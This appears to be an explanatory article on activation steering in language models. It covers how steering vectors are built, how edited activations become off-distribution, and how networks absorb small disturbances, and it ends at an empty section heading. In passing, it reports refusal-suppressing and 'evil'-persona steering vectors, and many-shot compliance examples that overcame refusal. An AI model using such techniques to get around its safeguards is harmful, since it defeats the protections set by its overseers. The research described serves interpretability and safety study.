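# How off-distribution activation states degrade language model behavior

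## How a language model's internal state is built and edited

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the vectors of numbers it holds for each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer, without changing its trained weights. The effect depends heavily on the strength of the edit. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) steered the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct toward the Eiffel Tower and gave it the prompt "Who are you?" The model presented itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and wrote repetitive gibberish at 11.

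The weights and the prompt are the same in both runs, so the failure between 8 and 11 occurs in the computation that leads from one token to the next.

### From one token to the next

Most language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that process text from left to right and predict one token at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation as a series of additions to a running vector. The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of d numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. That row is the token's starting vector h. Every layer then adds something to h, and the running total is the residual stream. In the formulation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, one layer makes two additions:

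h′ = h + ATTN(LN(h))

h″ = h′ + FFN(LN(h′))

ATTN is the attention block, FFN is the feed-forward block, LN is a normalization step, and h″ is the vector that the next layer receives. Since the blocks only add, earlier contributions stay in the sum. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 15, for example, is still part of the sum at layer 32 unless a later block adds its opposite.

Normalization rescales a vector to a standard size before a block processes it. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then apply a learned scale to each coordinate. For example, the two-dimensional vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54, so RMSNorm turns it into (0.85, 1.13) before the learned scale.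 The vector (30, 40) gives the same result. A block therefore receives the direction of h but almost no information about its length (the activation norm), although the residual stream itself retains the length.

Attention is the step at which a token takes in information from other tokens. It runs in several parallel units called heads. Each head multiplies the normalized vectors by learned matrices to produce a query q for the current token, and a key k and a value for the current token and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with the key of token j gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

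aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √dₖ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √dₖ)

Here dₖ is the number of coordinates in a key. The head uses these weights to average the values, and another matrix maps the average back to d dimensions for the residual stream. The weights sum to one, and the exponential exaggerates differences between scores. If two tokens have scaled scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the scores triple to 6 and 0, the first token's weight rises to 0.998. In trained models, a large share of the weight often goes to an attention sink, which is a token, usually the first, whose content matters little.

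The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe an interpretation in which the columns of the first matrix are pattern detectors, and each detector's output sets how much of a matching row of the second matrix is added to the residual stream. All information that moves between layers or between positions passes through that stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. An edit to the stream can therefore affect everything downstream, and most steering work makes its edits there.

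After the last layer, the model normalizes h again and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W to get y = LN(h)Wᵀ, which contains one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry. A softmax turns the logits into a probability for each possible next token. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token, while sampling draws at random from the distribution, usually after excluding unlikely tokens. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), a study of using steering to shorten mathematical reasoning, used typical sampling settings. It sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens the distribution, and only from tokens that were both among the 20 most likely and in the smallest set holding 95% of the probability. The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole procedure.

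### Why an edit outlasts its token

The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. A first pass over the prompt fills the cache at every layer. For each new token, the model then adds that token's keys and values to the cache and attends to those already stored.

If a researcher adds a vector to token 10's activation just after layer 15, the model computes that token's keys and values from the altered activations in layer 16 and above, then caches them. Token 11 isn't edited, but it attends to those cached entries, so its activations change too. Tokens 1 to 9 don't change, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues describe this as vertical spread through the layers and horizontal spread into later tokens in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen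 LLMs* (2025). They argue that steering at every step lets small changes compound until the model is oversteered, and they propose instead changing the cached keys and values once, after the prompt.

An edit also affects later predictions in a more ordinary way, by changing which token the model outputs. That token becomes part of the text on which all later predictions depend.

Vitenko measured how much edits affect later tokens through the cache alone, by holding the text fixed. He took 789 answers generated by a steered Qwen3-1.7B, totaling 1.93 million tokens, and ran each through the model twice, once with the edits and once without. The edits were applied only at paragraph breaks. For the roughly 1% of tokens that came right after an edited break, the median ratio between the two probabilities was 793. For all the others, which the edits could affect only through the cache, the median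 ratio was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2. Sparse edits therefore have very little effect through the cache, even though each added vector was as long as the activation it changed. The test doesn't cover edits at every token, which fill the cache with altered entries and also affect each new token directly.

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only a short span starting at the last prompt token, sometimes just that token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the behavioral control of steering throughout. The result appears to conflict with Vitenko's, but Vitenko held the text fixed, while Zhu and Zhu's models could write different text after the edit. Steering at the last prompt token directly affects the first word of the answer, and a changed opening can account for much of the effect by itself. The two results are compatible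 if much of the lasting effect of a brief edit comes from the changed text, though neither experiment separates the effect of the text from that of the internal state for the tasks Zhu and Zhu used.

### Steering vectors and SAE features

The usual edit is additive steering, which replaces an activation h with h + αv. The steering vector v is a direction associated with some concept or behavior, and the steering strength α sets how far h moves in that direction.

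The commonest recipe for v is the difference of means. Run the model on texts that show the concept and on texts that do not, record the activations at one layer, average each group, and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

In a simplified example where activations have only two coordinates, two joyful texts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2), and two neutral texts give (1, 3) and (1, 1), with mean (1, 2). The difference between the means is v = (3, 0). Its second coordinate is 0 because both groups have the same mean there, even though the individual texts vary. Steering a new activation, (1, 4), means adding αv to it. With α = 1 it becomes (4, 4), whose first coordinate is typical of a joyful text. With α = 5 it becomes (16, 4), whose first coordinate is more than three times the largest in the four examples.

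Practical versions of this method differ mainly in how much data they use and where they add the vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarizes the two best-known ones. Activation Addition takes the difference between the activations of two prompts and adds it at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages this difference over many pairs of prompts and adds the result at every position during generation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used 500 generated responses that show a concept and 500 that show its opposite or come from an empty prompt, averaging the activations over all the tokens in each response.

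Plain averaging has a theoretical advantage. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that if the positive and negative activations in every pair differ by the same vector, the mean of the differences recovers that vector exactly. The direction of greatest variance, another popular choice, may point in a different direction, and the weights of a trained classifier can point roughly the right way but be much too short.

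Values of α from different papers are not directly comparable, because α multiplies the length of v and researchers scale v differently. Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly leave v at its natural length, so α = 1 adds the full difference of means. Louapre scales v to length 1, so α is the length of the added vector. Vitenko also uses a unit vector but multiplies it by the norm of the current activation, so α = 1 adds a vector as long as the activation itself. Activation norms at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B are about 15, so Louapre's strength of 8 would be roughly 0.5 on Vitenko's scale.

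Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions out of a very large stock. An encoder computes a value fᵢ(h) for each direction wᵢ, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the result:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) wᵢ

where b is a learned constant vector. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the use of many directions at once. Each direction, together with its value, is an SAE feature. The features come without labels, so researchers name them by looking at the texts on which their values are highest. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of the features had its highest values almost only on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. To steer with a feature, a researcher either adds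 its direction like any other steering vector or clamps it, that is, sets its value to a chosen level.

The sum is only approximate. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A good fit also doesn't guarantee that the model will still work when it runs on the reconstruction. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3 models by replacing the real activations with reconstructions. Qwen3-1.7B kept most of its predictive performance when activations were replaced in either of the first two layers. It lost markedly more when they were replaced in the next few layers, and the loss gradually shrank in deeper layers.

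### What the edits are for

One purpose of editing a model's internal state is to control its behavior. This is called steering. It needs no retraining, and researchers have applied it to refusal, hallucination, sycophancy and other behaviors. Vitenko's edits shortened Qwen3-1.7B's answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points.

Researchers also edit activations to test causal claims. A feature might be active whenever a bridge comes up and still have no influence on what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues therefore check both that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that changing the feature's value changes behavior in the corresponding way. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses greedy decoding, so that any difference between two outputs is due to α alone, and includes a run with α = 0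 as a control. Even with these controls, the inference depends on the edited state being one the model could plausibly have reached by itself. An activation that no ordinary text produces may affect the output through a mechanism the model otherwise never uses, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about how the model normally works.

### Measures of degradation

Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Taimeskhanov and colleagues computed the steered model's cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text, which shows how much the edit harms prediction in general. Louapre instead used the unsteered model to score the steered model's answers. High values may then mean that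 the answers are gibberish or that the steering worked, since an answer about the Eiffel Tower is an unlikely reply to most questions. A repetitive answer can have low perplexity, because the tenth copy of a phrase is easy to predict.

A direct measure of looping is the share of three-word sequences in an answer that repeat an earlier one. "The tower is the tower is the tower" contains six three-word sequences, and three of them are repeats, so its share is 0.5. Louapre found that in short answers, values above 0.2 tend to go with a real loss of fluency.

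KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions over the next token differ. If P is the unedited model's distribution and Q is the edited model's, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P × log(P/Q). It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, whether or not the change was intended. For example, if the unedited model gives two words probabilities of 0.5 each and the edited model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 (using natural logarithms).

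Accuracy on benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test) shows whether the model can still perform tasks. Vitenko counts an answer as wrong if it doesn't finish within the token limit, so a fall in accuracy can reflect overlong output as well as bad reasoning.

Finally, another language model can act as judge. Louapre had the open model GPT-OSS grade each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for presence of the concept, a scheme from the steering benchmark AxBench. The harmonic mean of the three grades is zero if any of them is zero, so a fluent answer that leaves out the Eiffel Tower gets the same score as gibberish about it. The judge is slow and its scale is coarse, but its fluency grades agree well with the quicker repetition count, with a correlation of −0.9 across Louapre's range of strengths. The measures also tend to worsen together.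 In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the effect of steering levels off as α grows, while perplexity and repetition get sharply worse beyond the strength chosen for use.

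## What makes an activation off-distribution

An edited activation can be abnormal before any later layer processes it, whereas perplexity, repetition counts and benchmark scores measure the model's output. The activation's length may be unusual, or its length may be ordinary but its coordinates may take values that rarely occur together. It may also differ, if only slightly, from every activation that a prompt can produce. Papers on steering use "off-manifold" for more than one of these conditions, where the manifold is the region that natural activations occupy.

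### Unusual length

A length test compares an activation's norm with the norms the model produces on ordinary text at the same layer. The layer matters because norms tend to grow with depth. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) measured the distances between activations of different prompts in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models. The raw distances grew from layer to layer along with the norms, but were roughly stable when divided by each layer's typical norm.

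Steering often takes an added vector at least about as long as the activation itself, according to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), which uses a generative model to move steered activations back toward natural ones. Adding the vector usually increases the activation's norm by less than the vector's own norm, because two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. The new norm is roughly √(a² + b²), where a is the activation's original norm and b is the steering vector's norm.

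In Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment, the activations had norms of about 15. This formula gives a norm of 17 at the strength of 8 that worked, and 18.6 at the strength of 11 that produced gibberish. The increases are 13% and 24%, a small difference for such a large change in the output. Rotating an activation doesn't change its norm, so checking the norm can't detect a rotation of any angle.

### Unusual combinations of coordinates

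The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how coordinates vary together. If natural activations at some layer have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance of an activation h is

D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

The covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and which ones vary together. The formula is equivalent to splitting the displacement from the mean into uncorrelated directions, dividing each part by the standard deviation in that direction, and taking the length of the result. A displacement of 5 therefore adds little to the distance in a direction where activations normally vary by 10, but a lot where they vary by 0.5.

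Suppose activations have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 25, and a covariance of 24. The two coordinates then nearly always rise and fall together, so natural activations form a narrow ellipse with a standard deviation of 7 along the diagonal and 1 across it. The points (5, 5) and (5, −5) both have length 7.07, and each of their coordinates is one standard deviation from its mean. But (5, 5) lies on the ellipse's long axis and has a Mahalanobis distance of 7.07/7 = 1.01, while (5, −5) lies on the short axis and has a distance of 7.07/1 = 7.07. Checking only the length or each coordinate separately would therefore miss that (5, −5) is abnormal.

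A distance of 7 is extremely large in two dimensions but would be far smaller than normal in 4,096, the width of Llama 3.1 8B. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution, D² is the sum of d squared standard normal variables, where d is the number of dimensions. Each square averages 1, so D² averages d and a typical D is about √d, which is 64 for 4,096 dimensions. The standard deviation of D is only about 0.7, regardless of the number of dimensions. Nearly all natural activations would therefore have distances between 62 and 66, so the mean activation, with a distance of 0, would be highly atypical.

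A large edit in one direction can have little effect on this total. Moving an activation by ten standard deviations along a single direction adds about 100 to D². In 4,096 dimensions, that raises D from 64 to only 64.8, which is within the normal range.

Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, and Σ is hard to estimate. At 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the estimate has no inverse if the sample contains fewer activations than dimensions. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, compute the distance over the 200 directions of greatest variance and add a term for the remaining directions. If activations were Gaussian, the typical distance would be about 14 over those 200 directions alone, compared with 64 over all 4,096 dimensions. Each layer and each version of the measure therefore needs its own threshold, for example the 99th percentile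 of distances for natural activations not used to estimate μ and Σ.

The formula also treats natural activations as a single ellipsoidal cloud. If they lie along a ring, it gives the ring's empty center a distance of 0. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) shows that this kind of curvature matters for steering. It fitted a curve through the activations that a model produces for number distributions with means from 300 to 700. Steering in a straight line between groups of activations gave predictions far from the intended distributions, while steering along the curve kept them much closer.

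### Activations that no prompt can produce

A model has a finite vocabulary and context window, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ prompts of ten tokens. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position, so prompts can produce only finitely many activations there. A finite set of points has no volume in a continuous space, so a vector chosen at random will almost surely match none of them.

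Steering vectors aren't random. Researchers compute them from the model's own activations, so a steered activation might conceivably coincide with a natural one. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that it almost surely does not. ("Non-surjective" here means that the mapping from prompts to activations doesn't reach the steered ones.)

The proof extends *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which shows that different prompts almost surely produce different last-token activations. Both proofs treat the activation as a function of the model's weights, Θ, and assume that every component is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. The common GELU nonlinearity is real-analytic, but ReLU is not because it has a corner at zero. Both proofs also assume that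 the weights are drawn at random, for instance from a Gaussian, and then trained for a finite number of gradient descent steps. For difference-of-means vectors, Mishra and colleagues add mild conditions on the contrasting texts: each group has at least two texts, their lengths vary, and no position holds the same token throughout a group.

The argument starts from a function that is zero exactly when a steered activation matches a natural one:

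g(Θ) = ‖r′(Θ) − (r(Θ) + v(Θ))‖²

Here r′ is the natural activation at some position of one prompt, r is the activation at some position of another prompt just before the edit at that position, and v is the steering vector. Since v is a difference between averages of activations, it is also a real-analytic function of the weights, and so is g. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has probability zero of landing in. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights, not necessarily a working language model, for which g is positive.

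When the natural activation is at position k and the steered one is at a different position i, Mishra and colleagues set every weight to zero except the position embeddings Pₖ and Pᵢ, which they choose to point in different directions. Position embeddings are vectors that the model adds to mark each token's position, so the activation at each position is now just its position embedding. A match would require v = Pₖ − Pᵢ, which is possible only if every positive text has length k and every negative text has length i. The condition on lengths excludes this, so g is positive. Other constructions handle the remaining cases. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of measure-zero sets has measure zero, so the conclusion holds for all prompts at once. Training doesn't undo it, because a gradient step almost never maps a region of weights with positive volume into a measure-zero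 set.

For random steering vectors, the theorem holds at any nonzero strength, since a random vector multiplied by 0.001 is still random. An adversary can choose v to be the difference between two natural activations, so that the steered activation matches a natural one at one position. Mishra and colleagues show that the steered run then almost surely diverges from the natural run at the next token.

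The theorem doesn't fully cover actual models, for two reasons. First, the construction above relies on adding position embeddings to token embeddings, as GPT-2 does. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so they need a different construction. Second, the theorem assumes real numbers of unlimited precision. With 16-bit numbers and 4,096 coordinates, there are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than there are distinct vectors, so some prompts must share an activation. These collisions seem to be very rare in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six models and found none. Von Strauss found none at full precision or after rounding activations to 8 bits, but found a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

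Mishra and colleagues tested the result on three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with one vector that suppresses refusal and another that induces an "evil" persona. They used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations in all three models, but it failed at the first token every time when given steered activations. The natural activation nearest to a steered one usually belonged to the original token, so choosing the nearest token at each position mostly reproduced the original prompt, which then led to an unsteered answer.

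SipIt considers only prompts of the same length as the original, so the researchers also put up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests before the prompt. In the Llama model, 32 or 64 examples often overcame refusal, as steering did, but the activations moved farther from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. The search covers a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so the evidence that no prompt reproduces the steered activations comes mainly from the proof. The experiments show that the steered activations were well separated from the natural ones the researchers tried, which the proof alone doesn't establish.

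A prompt can produce the same behavior as steering without reproducing the steered activation. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* uses an algorithm to search for a 20-token string that, when appended to a prompt, brings the activations just before the answer as close as possible to steered ones. With a vector for answering in German, these strings produced German answers to between 87% and 100% of 30 English prompts in four small models, although they matched the target activations only approximately. In Gemma-2-2B, the strings worked for 87% of prompts, and adding the vector itself at the same positions worked for 90%. Mishra and colleagues' theorem rules out an exact match between activations, but a prompt can still produce similar behavior, for example by asking for an answer in German. They therefore overstate their result when they at one point describe steered behavior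 as something no real prompt exhibits.

Exact reachability is a very strict test. Even rounding differences from processing several prompts in one batch can prevent an exact match, so Mishra and colleagues accept near-matches in their SipIt runs. Almost every edit fails the test, including edits with no visible effect. In the Llama and Gemma models, the persona vector produced the intended style at a strength of 1 and garbage at 2. No prompt produces the activations at either strength, so unreachability alone can't explain why the model collapses only at 2.

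### Harmless and pernicious divergence

The effect of an unnatural activation depends on what later layers compute from it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examined this problem for experiments that edit activations to learn how a model works. They first checked whether three common methods produce divergent activations, meaning ones outside the natural distribution:

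- Mean-difference patching is additive steering with a difference-of-means vector. They tested it on Llama 3 8B Instruct.
- SAE reconstruction replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's approximation of it. They tested this on the same model.
- Boundless DAS (distributed alignment search) learns a rotation of activation space in which certain coordinates represent a variable, and copies those coordinates from one run into another. They tested it on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters.

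Grant and colleagues compared edited and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one set into the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than that between two sets of natural activations. They plot the distances without giving numerical values, so the result shows that divergence is common but not how large it is relative to normal variation.

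A geometric example shows why copying coordinates tends to cause divergence. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2 × r from the origin and so 41% farther out than the disc's edge, even though each coordinate is natural on its own. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem.

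Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless to a claim about a computation if it doesn't change the computation's result. The simplest case is a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W. If Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v doesn't change the output. For example, let W = (1, 1), so that the layer adds its two inputs. Adding v = (3, −3) to h = (2, 1) gives (5, −2), but the sum is 3 in both cases. Even if the new activation is far outside the natural range, the change can't affect any later computation that receives only the sum.

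In a transformer, a large enough edit along a direction that a layer's weights map to zero can still weaken everything else in the activation, because normalization rescales the whole activation. RMSNorm would divide (2, 1) by 1.58 and (5, −2) by 3.81 before the multiplication, so the output would fall from 1.90 to 0.79.

Pernicious divergence makes the network compute its answer in a way it normally would not. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with four inputs and three ReLU units, each of which outputs zero whenever its total input is negative:

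- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds the three outputs and assigns the input to class A if the sum is positive and to class B otherwise. The difference between the average natural activations of the two classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the class B activations gives the last two rows below.

| Activation | Values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
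| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit turns both class B inputs into class A, but the first edited activation gets there only through unit 3, which is silent for every natural activation. The unit activates because the fourth coordinate is negative, which never happens naturally. A natural class A input also produces the sum of 0.5, so the problem can't be detected from the output. Moving the activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), silences unit 3 and brings the sum back to 0, so the network assigns the input to class B again.

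An edit like this can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and an input that represents context to the network. With the edit, the network still outputs class A when the context value is below 0.75, but outputs class C above that. Without the edit, it never outputs C at context values below 1. Someone who tested the edit only at context values below 0.75 would conclude that it was safe.

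Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the researcher's aim. The edit in the table works if the aim is just to make the network output class A, but the result is misleading if the aim is to learn how the network normally recognizes that class. A divergence can therefore be pernicious without degrading the text, since a steered model could write fluently through a pathway it never normally uses.

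Distance from natural activations doesn't distinguish harmless divergence from pernicious divergence, since a large movement may do no harm and a small one may activate a dormant unit. Liu and Chen looked for pernicious cases in four unmodified models of up to 7 billion parameters, using short tasks such as choosing a pronoun or a verb form. At most 0.8% of successful edits by standard methods depended on later neurons leaving their natural range. Their check would mostly miss cases where every neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unnatural.

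## How the network absorbs small disturbances

A small edit to an activation often leaves a model's output almost unchanged, even though no prompt can produce the edited activation. The usual explanation is that natural activations sit on activation plateaus, regions where later layers respond very little to small disturbances. Once a disturbance passes a certain size, the response rises steeply. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that change one activation and record the effect on a late layer or on the next prediction.

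### Rotating an activation

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, edited an early activation in GPT-2 small, at the last token of a ten-token text. They then measured the KL divergence between the new and the original next-token probabilities. In one version they rotated the activation, which changes its direction but not its length. If a is the activation and d⊥ is the part of the chosen direction d that is perpendicular to a, rotating by an angle α gives

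a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d⊥/‖d⊥‖

For example, rotating (3, 4) by 30° toward (−4, 3) gives (0.60, 4.96). Both vectors have length 5, and the distance between them is 2 × 5 × sin(15°) = 2.59.

Heimersheim and Mendel rotated natural activations in random directions and found that the output barely changed until about 40°, a large movement equal to 68% of the activation's length. When they started from artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution, they found no such flat stretch. The network is therefore insensitive to early edits only when they start from natural activations.

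Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built synthetic activations that imitate natural ones more closely. They combined SAE features, matching how often the features occur and how their directions relate to one another. The plateaus around these activations were still weaker than those around natural ones. An activation that an edit has already moved off-distribution may therefore be less protected against a further disturbance.

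The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the change in a late layer exceeds a chosen threshold. Angles from different experiments are therefore comparable only if the experiments use comparable thresholds.

### Stable regions between prompts

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) followed up this work by moving from one natural activation to another. They took two prompts that differ only in their last word and recorded the activations A and B at that word after the first layer. They then replaced A with A + t(B − A) for 50 values of t between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved.

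Both prompts in one pair began "The house at the end of the street was", but one ended in "very" and the other in "in", so the most likely next words were "quiet" and "a". As t increased, the output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed close to the first prompt's output, then jumped and stayed close to the second's. For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed fairly steadily. Janiak and colleagues infer that dissimilar prompts occupy separate stable regions, while similar prompts share one. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because those models distinguish even similar prompts more precisely.

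OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters were also tested on 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages. Larger models had steeper jumps. In OLMo models with random weights, the curves were close to straight lines. They steepened as training progressed, so the regions are learned.

Crossing a boundary between regions is also a much larger change than one neuron switching on. Along the path between two dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer's feed-forward block changed sign, but the path usually crossed only one boundary.

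### Where the flattening happens

Plateaus build up gradually from layer to layer. In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) repeated the interpolation in GPT-2 Large and recorded every later layer. Each layer made the flat stretches flatter and the jump between them steeper.

They then froze one type of block at a time, fixing its output at its average over the whole interpolation. Freezing the attention blocks barely changed the curves, but freezing the feed-forward blocks removed the plateaus. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm had nearly the same plateaus as the original, so the network can absorb small disturbances without normalization. However, this version was fine-tuned from a model with LayerNorm and may have learned a substitute in the process.

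The nonlinearity in a feed-forward block can make its response to a disturbance flat in some stretches and steep in others. GPT-2 uses the GELU function, which is almost flat for strongly negative inputs. Raising a unit's input from −3 to −2.5 changes its output by about 0.01, while raising the input from 0.5 to 1 changes the output by 0.50. A disturbance that reaches mostly inactive units therefore has little effect until it is large enough to activate some of them. Consistent with this, Shinkle and Heimersheim found that units changed sign at a higher rate near the boundary.

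A block that doesn't respond to a disturbance still leaves it in the residual stream until a later block cancels it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers routinely reverse part of the previous layer's contribution in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Qwen2 and Gemma. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly and in some directions canceled the change almost completely. The correction began to weaken when they amplified the contribution beyond twice its normal size.

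Correction between neighboring layers would explain a threshold and may strengthen plateaus in some models, but it can't be their general cause. Patrawala and colleagues found no such correction in GPT-2 or Phi models, yet Janiak and colleagues observed stable regions in both.

Later layers can also reduce a vector added from outside the model. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added concept vectors to Llama 3.1 8B and tracked how the activations differed from those in an unedited run. The part of the difference along the added vector decayed exponentially over later layers, and the activation's direction moved back toward its direction in the unedited run. Part of the effect may have moved into other directions, which the first measurement would miss.

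Recovery also depends on which layer is edited. When *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved activations to distant points at layers 7, 15 and 23, they tended to return toward their usual path. After edits at layer 31, the next to last, they often ended far from it.

### Random and meaningful directions

Two edits of the same length can have very different effects. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, which introduced Activation Addition. They steered GPT-2-XL with the difference between its activations for "Anger" and "Calm", and as a control added random vectors of the same length. At a coefficient of 1, the random vectors had no visible effect on the text. When scaled to match a coefficient of 10, nearly ten times the norm of the activations, the random vectors changed the text noticeably but left it about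 as coherent as before.

The result is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. The random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, as measured by KL divergence. It may have shifted many probabilities slightly without favoring any particular topic. The edit also altered only two tokens near the start of the prompt, so the model could still use the unedited tokens. Turner and colleagues report that editing the last token reliably broke the syntax.

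A purely random direction also doesn't represent a typical edit well, because natural activations vary far more in some directions than in others. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared edits of equal length on about 2 million tokens. Adding the difference between two natural activations changed the output more than adding a purely random vector. But adding the difference between two artificial activations, drawn at random from a distribution with the natural mean and covariance, had almost the same effect as adding the natural difference. Most of the extra sensitivity therefore came from the general pattern of variation in activations rather than from anything specific to real texts.

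Heimersheim and Mendel first found that a push toward another natural activation leaves the plateau earlier than a push toward a random one, but the gap nearly disappeared with directions that avoid subtracting the original activation. The original pushes both partly subtract that activation, which has a large effect of its own. Heimersheim added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in the finding. In an experiment by Giglemiani and colleagues, the steepest change came on average at step 41 of 100 toward natural activations and at step 52 toward random ones. The same objection applies to this result, because they used the same kind of push.

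Lee and Heimersheim's comparison also shows that a more abnormal activation does not always do more damage. A purely random vector usually adds more Mahalanobis distance than a vector of the same length that follows the natural covariance, because more of it lies in directions where activations hardly vary. The random vector still changes the output less.

The same correction helps explain why replacing an activation with its sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstruction changes GPT-2's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a purely random direction. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed this difference, but when they used random directions with the natural covariance of activations, the gap mostly closed at layer 6 and narrowed by varying amounts at other layers. SAE errors are also far from random noise. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*,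 a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm.

Comparisons between steering vectors often don't control for length. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) concludes that coherence depends on direction as well as size, citing an autonomy vector that worked at a strength of 3 and a deference vector that caused collapse at the same strength. But the deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so this comparison can't show whether direction or size caused the collapse.

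### Feature-specific error correction

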